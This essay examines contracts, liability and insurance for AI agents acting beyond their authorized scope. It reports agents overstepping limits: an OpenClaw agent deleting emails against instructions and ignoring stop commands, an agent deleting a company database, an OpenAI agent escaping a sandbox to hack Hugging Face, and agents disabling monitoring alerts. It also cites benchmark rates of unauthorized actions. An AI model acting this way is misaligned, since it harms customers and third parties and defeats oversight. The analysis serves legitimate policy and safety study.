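Paying for a result can make the rest of the work worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If two tasks compete for a worker's time and her employer can measure only one, a bonus for that task gives her a reason to spend less time on the other. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to pay a flat wage.

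An AI agent doesn't work for money, so the payment terms influence the provider, which decides how to configure and improve the agent. Under most of these support contracts, the provider earns nothing when its agent passes a difficult case to a human, so it has a reason to make the agent slow to do so. The incentive is more obvious when Fin's agent assesses sales prospects. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin charges $9.99 when the agent judges that a prospect meets the customer's criteria and $0.99 when it judges that the prospect doesn't. Fin therefore has a reason to make its agent approve more prospects. The customer writes the criteria and can look up the conversations it paid for, which should limit any abuse.

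A broader measure can capture more of an agent's effects. Faegre Drinker suggests that parties who find quality hard to measure could compare the customer's total spending with past years and share the savings. The calculation should include the time staff spend reviewing the agent's work, since an agent that needs constant supervision may save very little. The firm acknowledges that this wouldn't settle concerns about accuracy. An invoice agent could also produce large savings by paying suppliers late.

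Holmström and Milgrom also considered restrictions as a substitute for bonuses. An employer who can't measure how well an employee does her main job can forbid activities that compete with it, such as outside work during office hours. In their model, the harder her performance is to measure, the more activities the employer should forbid.

### Delegation without payment for results

Another line of economic theory drops payment for results. Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) describes a principal who has to rely on someone better informed, whose preferences differ from hers. Her only power is to choose which decisions the delegate may make.

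Suppose the manufacturer's suppliers often add a disputed surcharge of up to $1,000, and the agent decides how much of it to pay. The right amount depends on facts the agent can find in the documents but the manufacturer doesn't have time to look up. The agent consistently pays $200 more than the manufacturer would want, perhaps because the provider tuned it to avoid complaints from suppliers. The calculation works whatever the cause, as long as the tendency is steady.

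In the standard version of the model, amounts run from 0 to 1, so $1,000 is 1 and the agent's excess is 0.2. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The manufacturer's loss is the square of the difference between the payment and the right amount, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones.

If the manufacturer sets no limit, the agent always overpays by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. Giving the agent no discretion is worse. The best fixed payment is then 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, because a fixed payment does not depend on what the agent knows about the case.

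A cap does better than either. With a cap of c, the agent overpays by 0.2 whenever the right amount is below c − 0.2, and pays exactly c otherwise. The average loss is

0.04 × (c − 0.2) + ((1 − c)³ + 0.2³) / 3.

Raising the cap, c, slightly adds 0.04 to the loss and removes (1 − c)² per unit of increase, so the loss is lowest when (1 − c)² = 0.04, which gives c = 0.8. The average loss is then 0.04 × 0.6 for payments below the cap plus 0.016/3 for payments at the cap, or about 0.029. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved this version in 1991 and showed that a more elaborate set of permitted payments can't do better.

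The cap works because it counteracts the agent's tendency to overpay. When the right surcharge is $700, an unrestricted agent pays $900 and a capped one pays $800. When the right surcharge is $950, the cap makes the agent pay too little, but such cases are rare enough that the cap is still worthwhile. The more the agent tends to overpay, the lower the cap should be. If it tends to overpay by $500, the best cap is also $500. The agent always wants to pay at least that much, so it always pays exactly $500 and has no discretion.

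Most of the remaining loss, 0.024 of the 0.029, comes from overpayments below $800. The cap permits these, so the agent breaches no limit by making them. The model also assumes that the agent reads every document correctly and that the manufacturer knows the size of the bias. If the agent transposed a digit, the cap would limit the damage only if the mistake made the payment larger. The model doesn't let a person approve a payment above the cap, although the invoice agent's scope declaration does.

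### What users objected to

Customers may value limits for reasons that a calculation of losses misses. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students gave it five tasks, including finding a tuition deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor, and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

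The students wanted the agent to ask before acting more in the email task than in the others (an average of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85), and they trusted it less (3.10, compared with at least 3.80). In written comments, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret what the agent did without their authorization rather than any error in the work.

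The evidence that users mind unauthorized action more than incorrect output is weaker than it sounds. The task description told the agent to draft and send the email, so it arguably had permission. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for review. The email task also scored lowest for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the lost trust may reflect worse work. The agent made few serious errors, so there is little to compare the regret with, and the researchers inferred the regret from comments instead of asking students to rate it. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that all the students did the tasks in the same order, and that the findings depend on one agent design, which shows no preview before sending.

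The students clearly wanted to approve an irreversible step before it happened. A guarantee of results wouldn't give them that, however high the accuracy target. Some business products already separate preparing an action from completing it. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* describes an agent from the software company Coupa that chooses which approved invoices belong in a payment run and prepares the batch for release. One Coupa customer put the cost at about $27 and the saving at $2,000 of staff time in a single week, which suggests an agent can be valuable without the power to send money.

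### Choosing between the two promises

A result promise works best when the parties can agree on what counts as success and someone other than the provider can easily check it. Whether a supplier received the right amount is a fairly good measure, at least for a manufacturer with enough invoices to sample, but shopper satisfaction is a poor one. Some contracts avoid the problem by promising care instead of results. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 1)* describes agreements in which the provider promises to train and monitor the agent and to intervene when necessary, without accepting responsibility for everything the agent does.

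Limits matter more when a single action can be very costly. At 2,000 payments a month, a 99 percent target allows 20 errors. If each takes $30 of staff time to correct, the total is $600, which the manufacturer can afford. But if one of the 20 is a $40,000 transfer to a fraudster, the provider has still met its target. A $5,000 payment limit would hold that transfer for approval, though it wouldn't make the other 19 payments more accurate.

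A scope promise also requires the parties to know in advance which actions the job needs. Paying an invoice takes only a few, and they hardly vary from month to month. An agent investigating why a shipment disappeared might need to search shipping records, write to a port and question a customs broker, in an unpredictable order. A list of permitted actions long enough to allow that investigation would exclude very little. The customer would do better to pay for finding the shipment and forbid only a few dangerous actions, such as offering compensation.

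Limiting actions can also work better when the customer supplies the data the agent relies on. Suppose the manufacturer finds 40 errors in 2,000 invoices, twice the permitted number, but 25 of them come from outdated prices in its own purchase orders. The provider will argue that it is responsible for only 15 and has met the target, and the cause of every error will have to be traced. Mayer Brown expects providers to ask for exceptions for faulty customer data in other parts of the contract, and they would presumably want one for the error target too. A payment limit avoids this dispute because it applies regardless of who supplied the bad data.

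For most agents, some of these considerations favor paying for results and others favor limiting actions, so many contracts will need both. Mayer Brown recommends accuracy targets together with a warranty that the agent will stay within its authority, and thinks providers will give the warranty more readily if the customer defines that authority precisely. Combining the two departs from Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which payment by results and freedom of action tend to go together, as they do for a salesperson on commission who sets her own hours. Unlike that salesperson, an AI agent often spends the customer's money. A support agent can settle many complaints by offering a $50 refund, which earns the provider its $0.99 fee and costs the retailer $50.99 in total. Requiring approval for refunds above $20 would remove most of the incentive to do this, although the agent could still settle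 many complaints with $19 refunds.

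## What do contracts for AI agents say about scope, and who pays for a breach?

When an AI agent goes beyond what it was allowed to do, the customer usually pays. Providers still sell most agents on terms written for ordinary software, which leave customers responsible for how they use the product. Law firms have proposed clauses under which a provider would promise to keep its agent within limits and pay if the agent exceeded them, but it isn't clear how many providers have signed anything like them.

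### The terms customers usually get

Suppliers typically provide agents "as is" unless the customer negotiates hard, according to *Agentic AI: The liability gap your contracts may not cover* (Clifford Chance, 2026). They disclaim responsibility for accuracy and often tell customers not to rely on the output, which for an agent includes its actions. If an agent wrongly authorises a payment, the customer may have to absorb the loss even if it configured the agent correctly.

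The usual indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses or legal claims, doesn't help much because it typically applies only when someone claims that the product infringes their intellectual property. Most contracts also exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer pays. If the manufacturer pays $30,000 a year for its invoice agent and the agent sends $50,000 to a fraudster, a cap of one year's fees means the manufacturer loses at least $20,000, and the disclaimer may prevent it from recovering anything.

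Bristows sees much the same in Britain, where suppliers often add a few terms about agents to a standard software contract. These contracts typically require the customer to have people review the agent's actions. That made sense for software that drafted emails, but a customer that buys an agent so that its staff can stop checking invoices may breach the contract when they do. The firm thinks it is unclear how courts would enforce such terms for highly autonomous agents, because courts are reluctant to reduce a party's core obligation to a "mere declaration of intent".

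GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA* introduces a free contract template, published in October 2025, for companies that sell agents. The announcement quotes a software executive complaining that standard contracts don't settle who is liable when an agent makes a decision. The template settles this in the provider's favour by classifying the agent as a tool that assists human judgement and leaving the customer fully responsible for business decisions, including those the agent carries out. GitLaw recommends capping damages at twelve months' fees and having the customer indemnify the provider if the customer fails to maintain the required human oversight. It is not known how many companies use the template.

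Many providers build their agents on another company's model, so a provider that offered more generous terms might have trouble passing on the cost. Stern and Greenwood found in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that many model developers put a great deal of liability on the agent's provider, including one-way indemnities and uncapped liability for certain claims. If the model fails to follow an instruction and the agent pays $7,200 without approval, the provider probably can't recover the money from the model's developer.

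### Mayer Brown's outsourcing model

Mayer Brown based its February 2026 proposal on outsourcing contracts. Companies have long paid outside firms to run jobs such as payroll, and lawyers have worked out terms for what those firms' staff may do. Mayer Brown argues that a provider whose agent does one specific job, such as answering suppliers' questions about payments, is selling a similar service, because the customer has little control over how the agent works. A customer that builds its own agents from general-purpose tools has far more control, so the case for making the provider pay is weaker.

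The contract would include a "delegation of authority" that lists what the agent may and may not do. For example, a support agent might be allowed to offer a service visit but not a refund. Separate "policy guardrails" would govern how the agent works, including when it must stop and ask a person. In the invoice agent's declaration, the ban on changing bank details belongs in the delegation, and the $5,000 approval rule belongs in the guardrails. The provider would warrant that its service materially conforms to the delegation and the guardrails.

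The word "materially" leaves room for argument. An unapproved payment of $5,040 probably isn't a material departure from a $5,000 limit, and one of $40,000 surely is, but the parties could dispute one of $7,200 for months. A customer that wants a firm payment limit should make sure "materially" doesn't apply to it.

If the agent exceeds its authority or breaches the guardrails and somebody sues the customer over it, the provider would also indemnify the customer. For example, the invoice agent might email one supplier's prices to a competitor, and the supplier might sue the manufacturer for revealing them. The indemnity covers third-party claims, so it wouldn't cover the manufacturer's own loss of the $50,000 that went to the fraudster. The manufacturer would have to recover that through the warranty, subject to any cap.

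Mayer Brown expects providers to ask for exceptions so that they don't pay for harm caused by the customer's misconfiguration or faulty data, or by actions that the agent referred to the customer's staff for approval and they approved. Each exception is reasonable, but the one for approvals could be too broad. A manager might approve a $7,200 payment for "goods received" because the agent mistakenly reported that the goods had arrived. The customer could limit this exception to approvals where the agent's request described the action accurately.

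Mayer Brown's view that providers will more readily warrant precise limits is plausible, because a provider can test before signing whether its software ever pays out more than $5,000 without approval. If it promises instead that the agent will make no improper payments, it takes on the risk of fraud by any supplier. But a provider also has a reason to prefer generous limits. It could safely warrant that the agent will never pay anyone more than $1 million, a precise limit that would be nearly useless to a manufacturer whose invoices rarely exceed $10,000.

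### What can an agent do "knowingly"?

The model clauses from Vorys sort an agent's actions into four classes. The agent may perform "autonomous" actions by itself. It may suggest "recommend" actions but not perform them, and it needs a person's consent to perform "human approval" actions. It may neither perform nor recommend "prohibited" actions. The invoice agent's payments of up to $5,000 would be autonomous until it reached its daily limit, and larger payments would need human approval.

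Changes to bank details are harder to place. "Recommend" is a better class for them than "prohibited", even though the declaration forbids the agent to make them, because an agent that can only recommend a change still can't edit the record. Vorys' definition of the prohibited class bars even a recommendation, and the manufacturer would want the agent to tell someone if a supplier really had moved to a new bank.

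Vorys also gives examples of actions that the parties might ban, including contacting a regulator, modifying security controls and accepting another company's online terms. The last is easy to overlook, since an agent that logs in to a supplier's website to download an invoice may first have to click "I agree". That could bind the manufacturer to terms that nobody there has read.

The weak point is the commitment that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its limits. For a human clerk, "knowingly" separates ignoring a limit from misreading an amount, and a court can question her and read her emails to find out which she did. What a court should look for in an agent is much less clear. If an agent counts as knowing a limit whenever the limit was in the text the model was working from, a provider could avoid a breach by leaving it out. A court could instead look for a mention of the limit in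 the model's written reasoning, but models don't always write their reasoning down, and what they write doesn't reliably show how they reached a decision. If only the knowledge of the provider's staff counts, hardly any overstep will count as knowing, because staff usually find out afterwards.

An agent's own explanation isn't conclusive either. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the database of a company called PocketOS in April 2026, then wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. A model can generate such a list from its instructions, whatever happened at the time.

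Criminal law has a similar problem. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who argued that American hacking law fits agents badly because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Prosecutors are stuck with that wording until Congress changes it. The parties to a contract can simply choose different words. For the invoice agent, they might write:

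> 1. The Provider is in breach if the Log or the Customer's own records show that the Agent:
>
>    (a) made a payment above $5,000, or one that took the Agent's total payments for the day above $50,000, without an earlier Approval;
>
>    (b) paid an account that was not on the Supplier List at the time; or
>
>    (c) changed a supplier's bank details or sent a message outside the Customer's company.
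>
> 2. An Approval counts only if a person named in Schedule B gave it for the same supplier and amount.
>
> 3. A day runs from midnight to midnight, Chicago time.
>
> 4. It does not matter what the Agent or the Provider knew or intended.
>
> 5. The Provider will keep the Log where the Agent cannot alter it. A payment by the Agent that is missing from the Log is a breach.

Under this version, anyone with access to the payment and approval records can show that the $7,200 payment was a breach. The agent needs its own login so that people can tell its payments from a clerk's. The clause leaves out the rule on how the agent may use supplier data, which nobody can check from a log.

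### What a harmless overstep is worth

If the manufacturer proves the breach, it will probably receive only a token sum, because courts generally award damages to make up for a loss, and it owed its supplier the $7,200 anyway. If the parts had failed inspection that morning, the manufacturer could claim whatever it couldn't recover from the supplier, but it would have to show that the approver would have stopped the payment.

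The parties can agree in advance on a fixed sum, such as a $500 credit, for each time the agent exceeds its limits. American and English courts won't enforce a sum they consider a penalty, so it should be related to a real cost, such as the staff time needed to find out how the agent got past an approval step. The customer can also negotiate rights it can use without having suffered a loss. Bristows recommends a clear right to suspend the agent quickly, and thinks the cleanest way out may be a right to end the contract without giving a reason.

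For larger losses, Vorys offers an indemnity that covers the customer's "losses" and "damages" as well as claims against the customer. That looks broader than Mayer Brown's version, although some courts read such wording as covering only third-party claims. The Vorys indemnity applies only if the provider's breach, or a failure of safeguards the provider controls, caused the unauthorized action. If the approval step runs on the manufacturer's accounting system and that system fails, the provider may owe nothing.

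### Reasonable care and excessive permissions

A British customer whose contract doesn't mention scope still has some protection, because the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 implies a term that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill. According to Bristows, a supplier can meet that term by showing that it took reasonable care in developing the agent, by the industry's standard at the time.

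Suppliers often exclude the implied term and promise "good industry practice" instead. There is no accepted standard for agents yet, but Bristows suggests that good practice might include testing before launch, keeping logs and starting with tightly restricted agents on clearly defined tasks. If courts agree, a supplier that gives a new agent unrestricted access to a customer's accounts could breach that promise even if the contract says nothing about the agent's scope.

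The customer would still have to prove a breach, which Bristows thinks is very difficult if the supplier followed defensible processes. The customer would also have to show that the breach, such as poor training, caused the agent to act as it did. Running the agent again on the same invoice may prove little, because it may behave differently. A promise about scope removes much of this difficulty, but only if someone has written down the limits.

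If the invoice agent uses its copy of a clerk's login to edit a bank account number, it acts within its technical permissions but outside the scope the customer intended, a gap that Bristows identifies. The provider could argue that the customer misconfigured the login, which would excuse the provider under Mayer Brown's exceptions. The customer could reply that a competent provider would have noticed the mistake. A contract can avoid this dispute by stating that the scope declaration prevails over what the login allows, and by making one party responsible for testing the login before launch.

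Buddle Findlay describes a harder case, in which the agent does something nobody intended but stays within the broad parameters it was given. If a supplier sends the same $3,000 invoice twice under different numbers, the agent might pay both without exceeding any limit. Neither law firm's scope warranty would cover the second payment.

### Third parties who haven't seen the limits

A scope clause binds only the provider and the customer. Suppose a supplier emails the manufacturer to offer a 3 percent discount in return for a two-year order, and the invoice agent replies "Accepted". The agent has broken its declaration by writing to someone outside the company, so the manufacturer can complain to the provider. But the supplier has never seen the declaration and expects its two-year order.

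Agency law distinguishes between a human representative's actual authority, which the principal has granted, and apparent authority, which a third party reasonably infers from the principal's conduct. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager may have to honour her $12,000 order even if it privately limited her to $10,000. Her own assurance that she has authority isn't enough, because the third party's belief has to rest on what the company did. By analogy, the manufacturer would be in a weak position if it had let the agent settle queries with this supplier by email for a year, but would have a better defence if the agent had never written to anyone before.

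Software can't be a legal agent, but Stern and Greenwood argue that a provider that operates an AI agent might be one. They have seen terms of service that state this explicitly. As a legal agent, the provider owes the customer loyalty as well as obedience, which could protect the customer in situations that no list of limits covers. Because this standard is high, other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors.

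The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, deals with software more directly by allowing it to form contracts for the person who uses it. So the manufacturer can't escape the two-year order just by pointing out that no human agreed to it.

The Act does provide some relief for errors. Stern and Greenwood discuss an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10(2) as letting the customer reverse the purchase if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error, and they note that no contract can take this right away. The section's wording is narrower, because it protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's software. A shopper who types 100 by accident has a good claim, but one whose agent misreads a correct request may not. The section doesn't protect a manufacturer, which isn't an individual.

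Another provision is more useful to companies. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to undo a transaction containing an error that the procedure would have caught. The manufacturer could agree with its suppliers to confirm any order above $10,000 by phone. It could also send them a letter saying that the agent has no power to accept offers. A supplier that has read the letter can't reasonably believe otherwise, so the letter may protect the manufacturer more than an extra page in its contract with the provider would.

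A customer can also accept an unauthorized act after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. If the manufacturer takes the discount for two months before it objects, it has probably accepted the whole deal, and the provider may argue that the manufacturer has also forgiven the overstep. Stern and Greenwood point out that a provider gains a similar argument if it lets customers review transactions before they become final and the customers don't object. A manufacturer that receives a daily log but doesn't read it should therefore have a clause saying that silence isn't approval.

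No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when an agent exceeds the limits its customer set. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer about fares, but that case didn't concern the limits of the chatbot's authority. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes two American cases that come closer. In one, a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday on the theory that its AI screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it. That theory could make a provider directly liable to people it has no contract with.

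The other case concerns a shopping agent from Perplexity, an AI company, which logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that the users' permission wasn't enough because Amazon hadn't given permission itself. Perplexity's appeal was pending in June. If the ruling stands, a customer's scope declaration can't authorize an agent to use someone else's website. For example, the manufacturer might allow its agent to collect invoices from a supplier's site, but the supplier might forbid automated visitors.

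### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not a customer, so OpenAI's contracts with its customers could not have settled who was liable for the break-in. A few weeks later, Stan (2026) concluded in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who was liable.

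Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks it is fairly simple to decide who is responsible for what an AI agent does. At a Reuters event in September, he objected to talk of agents that "break loose" and have desires of their own. He called them tools and said companies' records would show that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him comparing agents to a hammer, whose user should suffer the consequences.

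Ferguson is right that software shouldn't serve as an excuse, and since January 2026 California has not let anyone who builds, alters or uses an AI system defend a lawsuit by blaming the harm on the system acting by itself. But his account of the facts is too simple. An instruction to pass a hacking test is an instruction to hack something, but not necessarily Hugging Face. The hammer comparison works badly for a tool that chooses its own target. Ferguson could still hold the company responsible for giving the tool too much freedom, but not for ordering the attack.

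Brinsa notes that Ferguson's view also has no rule or court decision behind it, and that Ferguson took a narrower position in 2024. He argued then that the provider of a multipurpose writing tool should be liable for misuse only if it knew or had reason to know that a user would break the law, but he also supported a case against a company that had deceived consumers about what its AI could do. A provider that falsely advertises a limit on its agent's scope, such as "never pays without approval", could therefore face FTC action even though the public has no contract to enforce.

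California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, partly for deception. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety while knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also calls the company a public nuisance, a claim that is based on danger to the public and doesn't require a contract. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

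OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta says OpenAI itself reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That claim matters for contracts that depend on logs, because a provider can't prove that its agent kept to its limits if the agent was able to turn off the logging.

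### What insurers will cover

A provider that promises to pay for oversteps needs the money to do so, and for a small provider that may mean insurance. For years insurers covered AI by default, because their policies didn't mention it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how that is changing:

| Policy | What it mainly covers | How insurers now treat AI |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some advertising claims | They can add a standard exclusion for generative AI. |
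| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and some fraud | Many treat AI as another route to the same losses and still pay. |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that a technology product or service failed | Some exclude AI errors or decisions, while others add cover for listed AI risks. |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against a company's managers | Several exclude any claim that arises from using AI. |

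The general liability exclusion has the clearest published wording. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced it in January 2026 as an option. It removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which the form defines broadly enough to include almost any agent built on a language model. The invoice agent's provider would lose little cover, since a wrong payment injures nobody and general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. A company whose agent controls warehouse machinery would lose more, because the machinery could injure someone or damage property.

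Cyber insurance fits an overstep better, but still imperfectly. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, found that most insurers were clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, based on interviews with eight executives and with analysts. Most policies are written for security events, such as unauthorized access, but an agent can cause a loss with access that the company deliberately gave it. A written scope declaration might help the customer show that it never authorized the action, but the insurer could answer that the agent used a valid login.

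Some insurers may not cover losses from an agent's decision under a cyber policy if the agent was "acting as designed". If so, a customer would be more likely to receive a payout when its agent broke into a forbidden system than when the agent paid the wrong supplier through a system it was allowed to use.

Technology errors and omissions insurance is the policy most likely to apply when a customer sues the invoice agent's provider. Like an architect's policy, it often excludes liability taken on by contract. Armilla, which sells AI insurance and so benefits when companies worry about coverage, advises them to ask whether this exclusion leaves their indemnities and guarantees to customers uninsured. The question is a good one, because even a careful provider can break a scope promise, and that promise may be no better insured than a promise of accurate results.

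Several insurers sell separate cover for AI. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Fenwick considers these products early-stage, with few buyers so far. British insurers may be moving faster towards explicit cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some have begun to include AI cover in their main commercial policies, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

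Most of this dedicated cover depends on performance or harm, not on whether the agent kept to declared limits. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, lists algorithmic errors, false output and drift in model accuracy among the risks that Armilla covers. MKIII, an Armilla client, offers lenders an insured warranty on its loan model's accuracy. Another insurer, AIUC, covers agents from the voice software company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses from false output, according to TBPN's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

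Declared limits matter more when an insurer decides whom to cover. AIUC certifies agents against its own standard. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the standard's requirements, which include safeguards that stop an agent from acting beyond its intended scope and authorized privileges. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk. But a certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes, so the security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises customers to check which agent, tools and model versions the auditor examined. He also compares AIUC's arrangement to the one that led to inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any bad agent they certified.

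An insurer could also make the limits part of the policy. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This plan gives Harbor a direct interest in limits that software can enforce.

AgentInsured advertises a planned European policy that would cover losses an agent causes while acting within its authorized scope, but exclude actions outside the scope that AgentInsured had certified. Under such a policy, the insurer would pay if the invoice agent sent $3,000 to the wrong supplier. If the agent sent $50,000 to a fraudster without approval, the manufacturer would have to seek compensation from its provider. Because the policy is only planned, it is poor evidence of where the market is going.

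## Do agents keep to limits that are only stated in words?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she twice told it to stop, in different words, and it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

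Ahmed (2026) describes the same incident in Fortune's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* and quotes Yue calling it a "rookie mistake". All the accounts rely on Yue's own posts, but they differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete some.

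OpenClaw had the technical permission to delete emails, so Yue was relying only on an instruction to stop it. The manufacturer would be in the same position if the provider of its invoice agent put the scope declaration in the agent's instructions and did nothing else to enforce it. A provider needs to know how often agents exceed limits that are only stated in words before it promises a scope on that basis.

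### How agents lose track of a limit

Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far bigger. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Yue thinks the summary left out her instruction. Leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive may also have contributed, since she had previously removed the ones she found but wasn't sure she had found them all.

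An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) makes her explanation more plausible. An agent cleaned up an inbox under a rule that it needed the user's approval to delete anything. The researchers ran the task 20 times and continued each run in five ways after compaction, which gave 100 sessions. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary produced by compaction left out the rule. When the user restated the rule just after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 percent of sessions.

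Summaries seem to omit limits more often than tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) traces 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. A language model sorted the instructions, so the exact figures may be off, but the gap is wide.

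*The Missing Boundary* (2026) suggests that agents can exceed their limits after compaction because a summary can omit a prohibition and still read as a complete account of the job. In one scenario, the summary kept the goal of restoring a failed service and the fact that an earlier version was available, but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. Across the paper's tests, agents never exceeded their limits when the summary preserved them, but exceeded them 87 percent of the time when it did not.

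Agents can also become less likely to follow a prohibition as a conversation gets longer, even when it is still in the text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents given three requirements and five prohibitions. As the conversation grew, they kept meeting the requirements but increasingly broke the prohibitions, and the difference was significant in three of the four models compared. One requirement was to start each message with a status label, which the agents almost never forgot. A customer who saw the label every time could easily assume that the agent was following the other rules too.

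A provider can avoid some of this by keeping the scope declaration out of the text that gets summarised. OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction, and after the incident the agent wrote Yue's rule into it. *Governance Decay* (2026) recommends pinning limits in a similar way, partly because an attacker could otherwise manipulate the summary so that it omits one. For the invoice agent, the provider could do something even simpler. Because each payment is a short job, it could start a new session for every invoice, with the full declaration at the top. The running total for the $50,000 daily limit would then have to come from somewhere other than the agent's memory.

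### How often agents overstep on short tasks

Agents also overstep their limits on tasks too short for them to forget much. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 test tasks ranging from travel bookings to legal filings. They based 44 of the tasks on documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorized, and made the other 242 by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent in those 44.

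Each task has an instruction, a list of outcomes that count as finishing the job, and a list of specific actions that go beyond it. A run counts as an overstep if the agent takes any of those actions, whether or not it finishes the job. In one task, the user asks why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply through the user's account.

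The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before acting, and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. This gave 24 configurations, with 6,864 runs in total. The agent was able to take the forbidden actions, but could always finish its task without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused if it proposed going beyond its limits, but never warned it unprompted.

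Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had overstepped. A person who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with 97. In one disputed run, which lawyers could also disagree about, the user had asked the agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought this went beyond the instruction, while the model treated the extra details as context.

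Agents overstepped their limits in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they finished the job, at 19.1 percent. A customer who checks only whether the work got done would miss nearly all of the oversteps.

The oversteps seem to cluster in particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2 percent chance of an overstep, about 47 percent of these sets of three runs would contain at least one, but only 24.3 percent did. This is mildly good news for providers, because they can find a failure that recurs on the same task before they sell the agent.

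### What made oversteps more or less likely

Zhang and colleagues also compared runs that differed in one respect:

| Runs | Overstepped | Compared with | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% | Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | Malicious instructions | 17.6% |
| Overstep would do direct harm | 17.9% | Overstep would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
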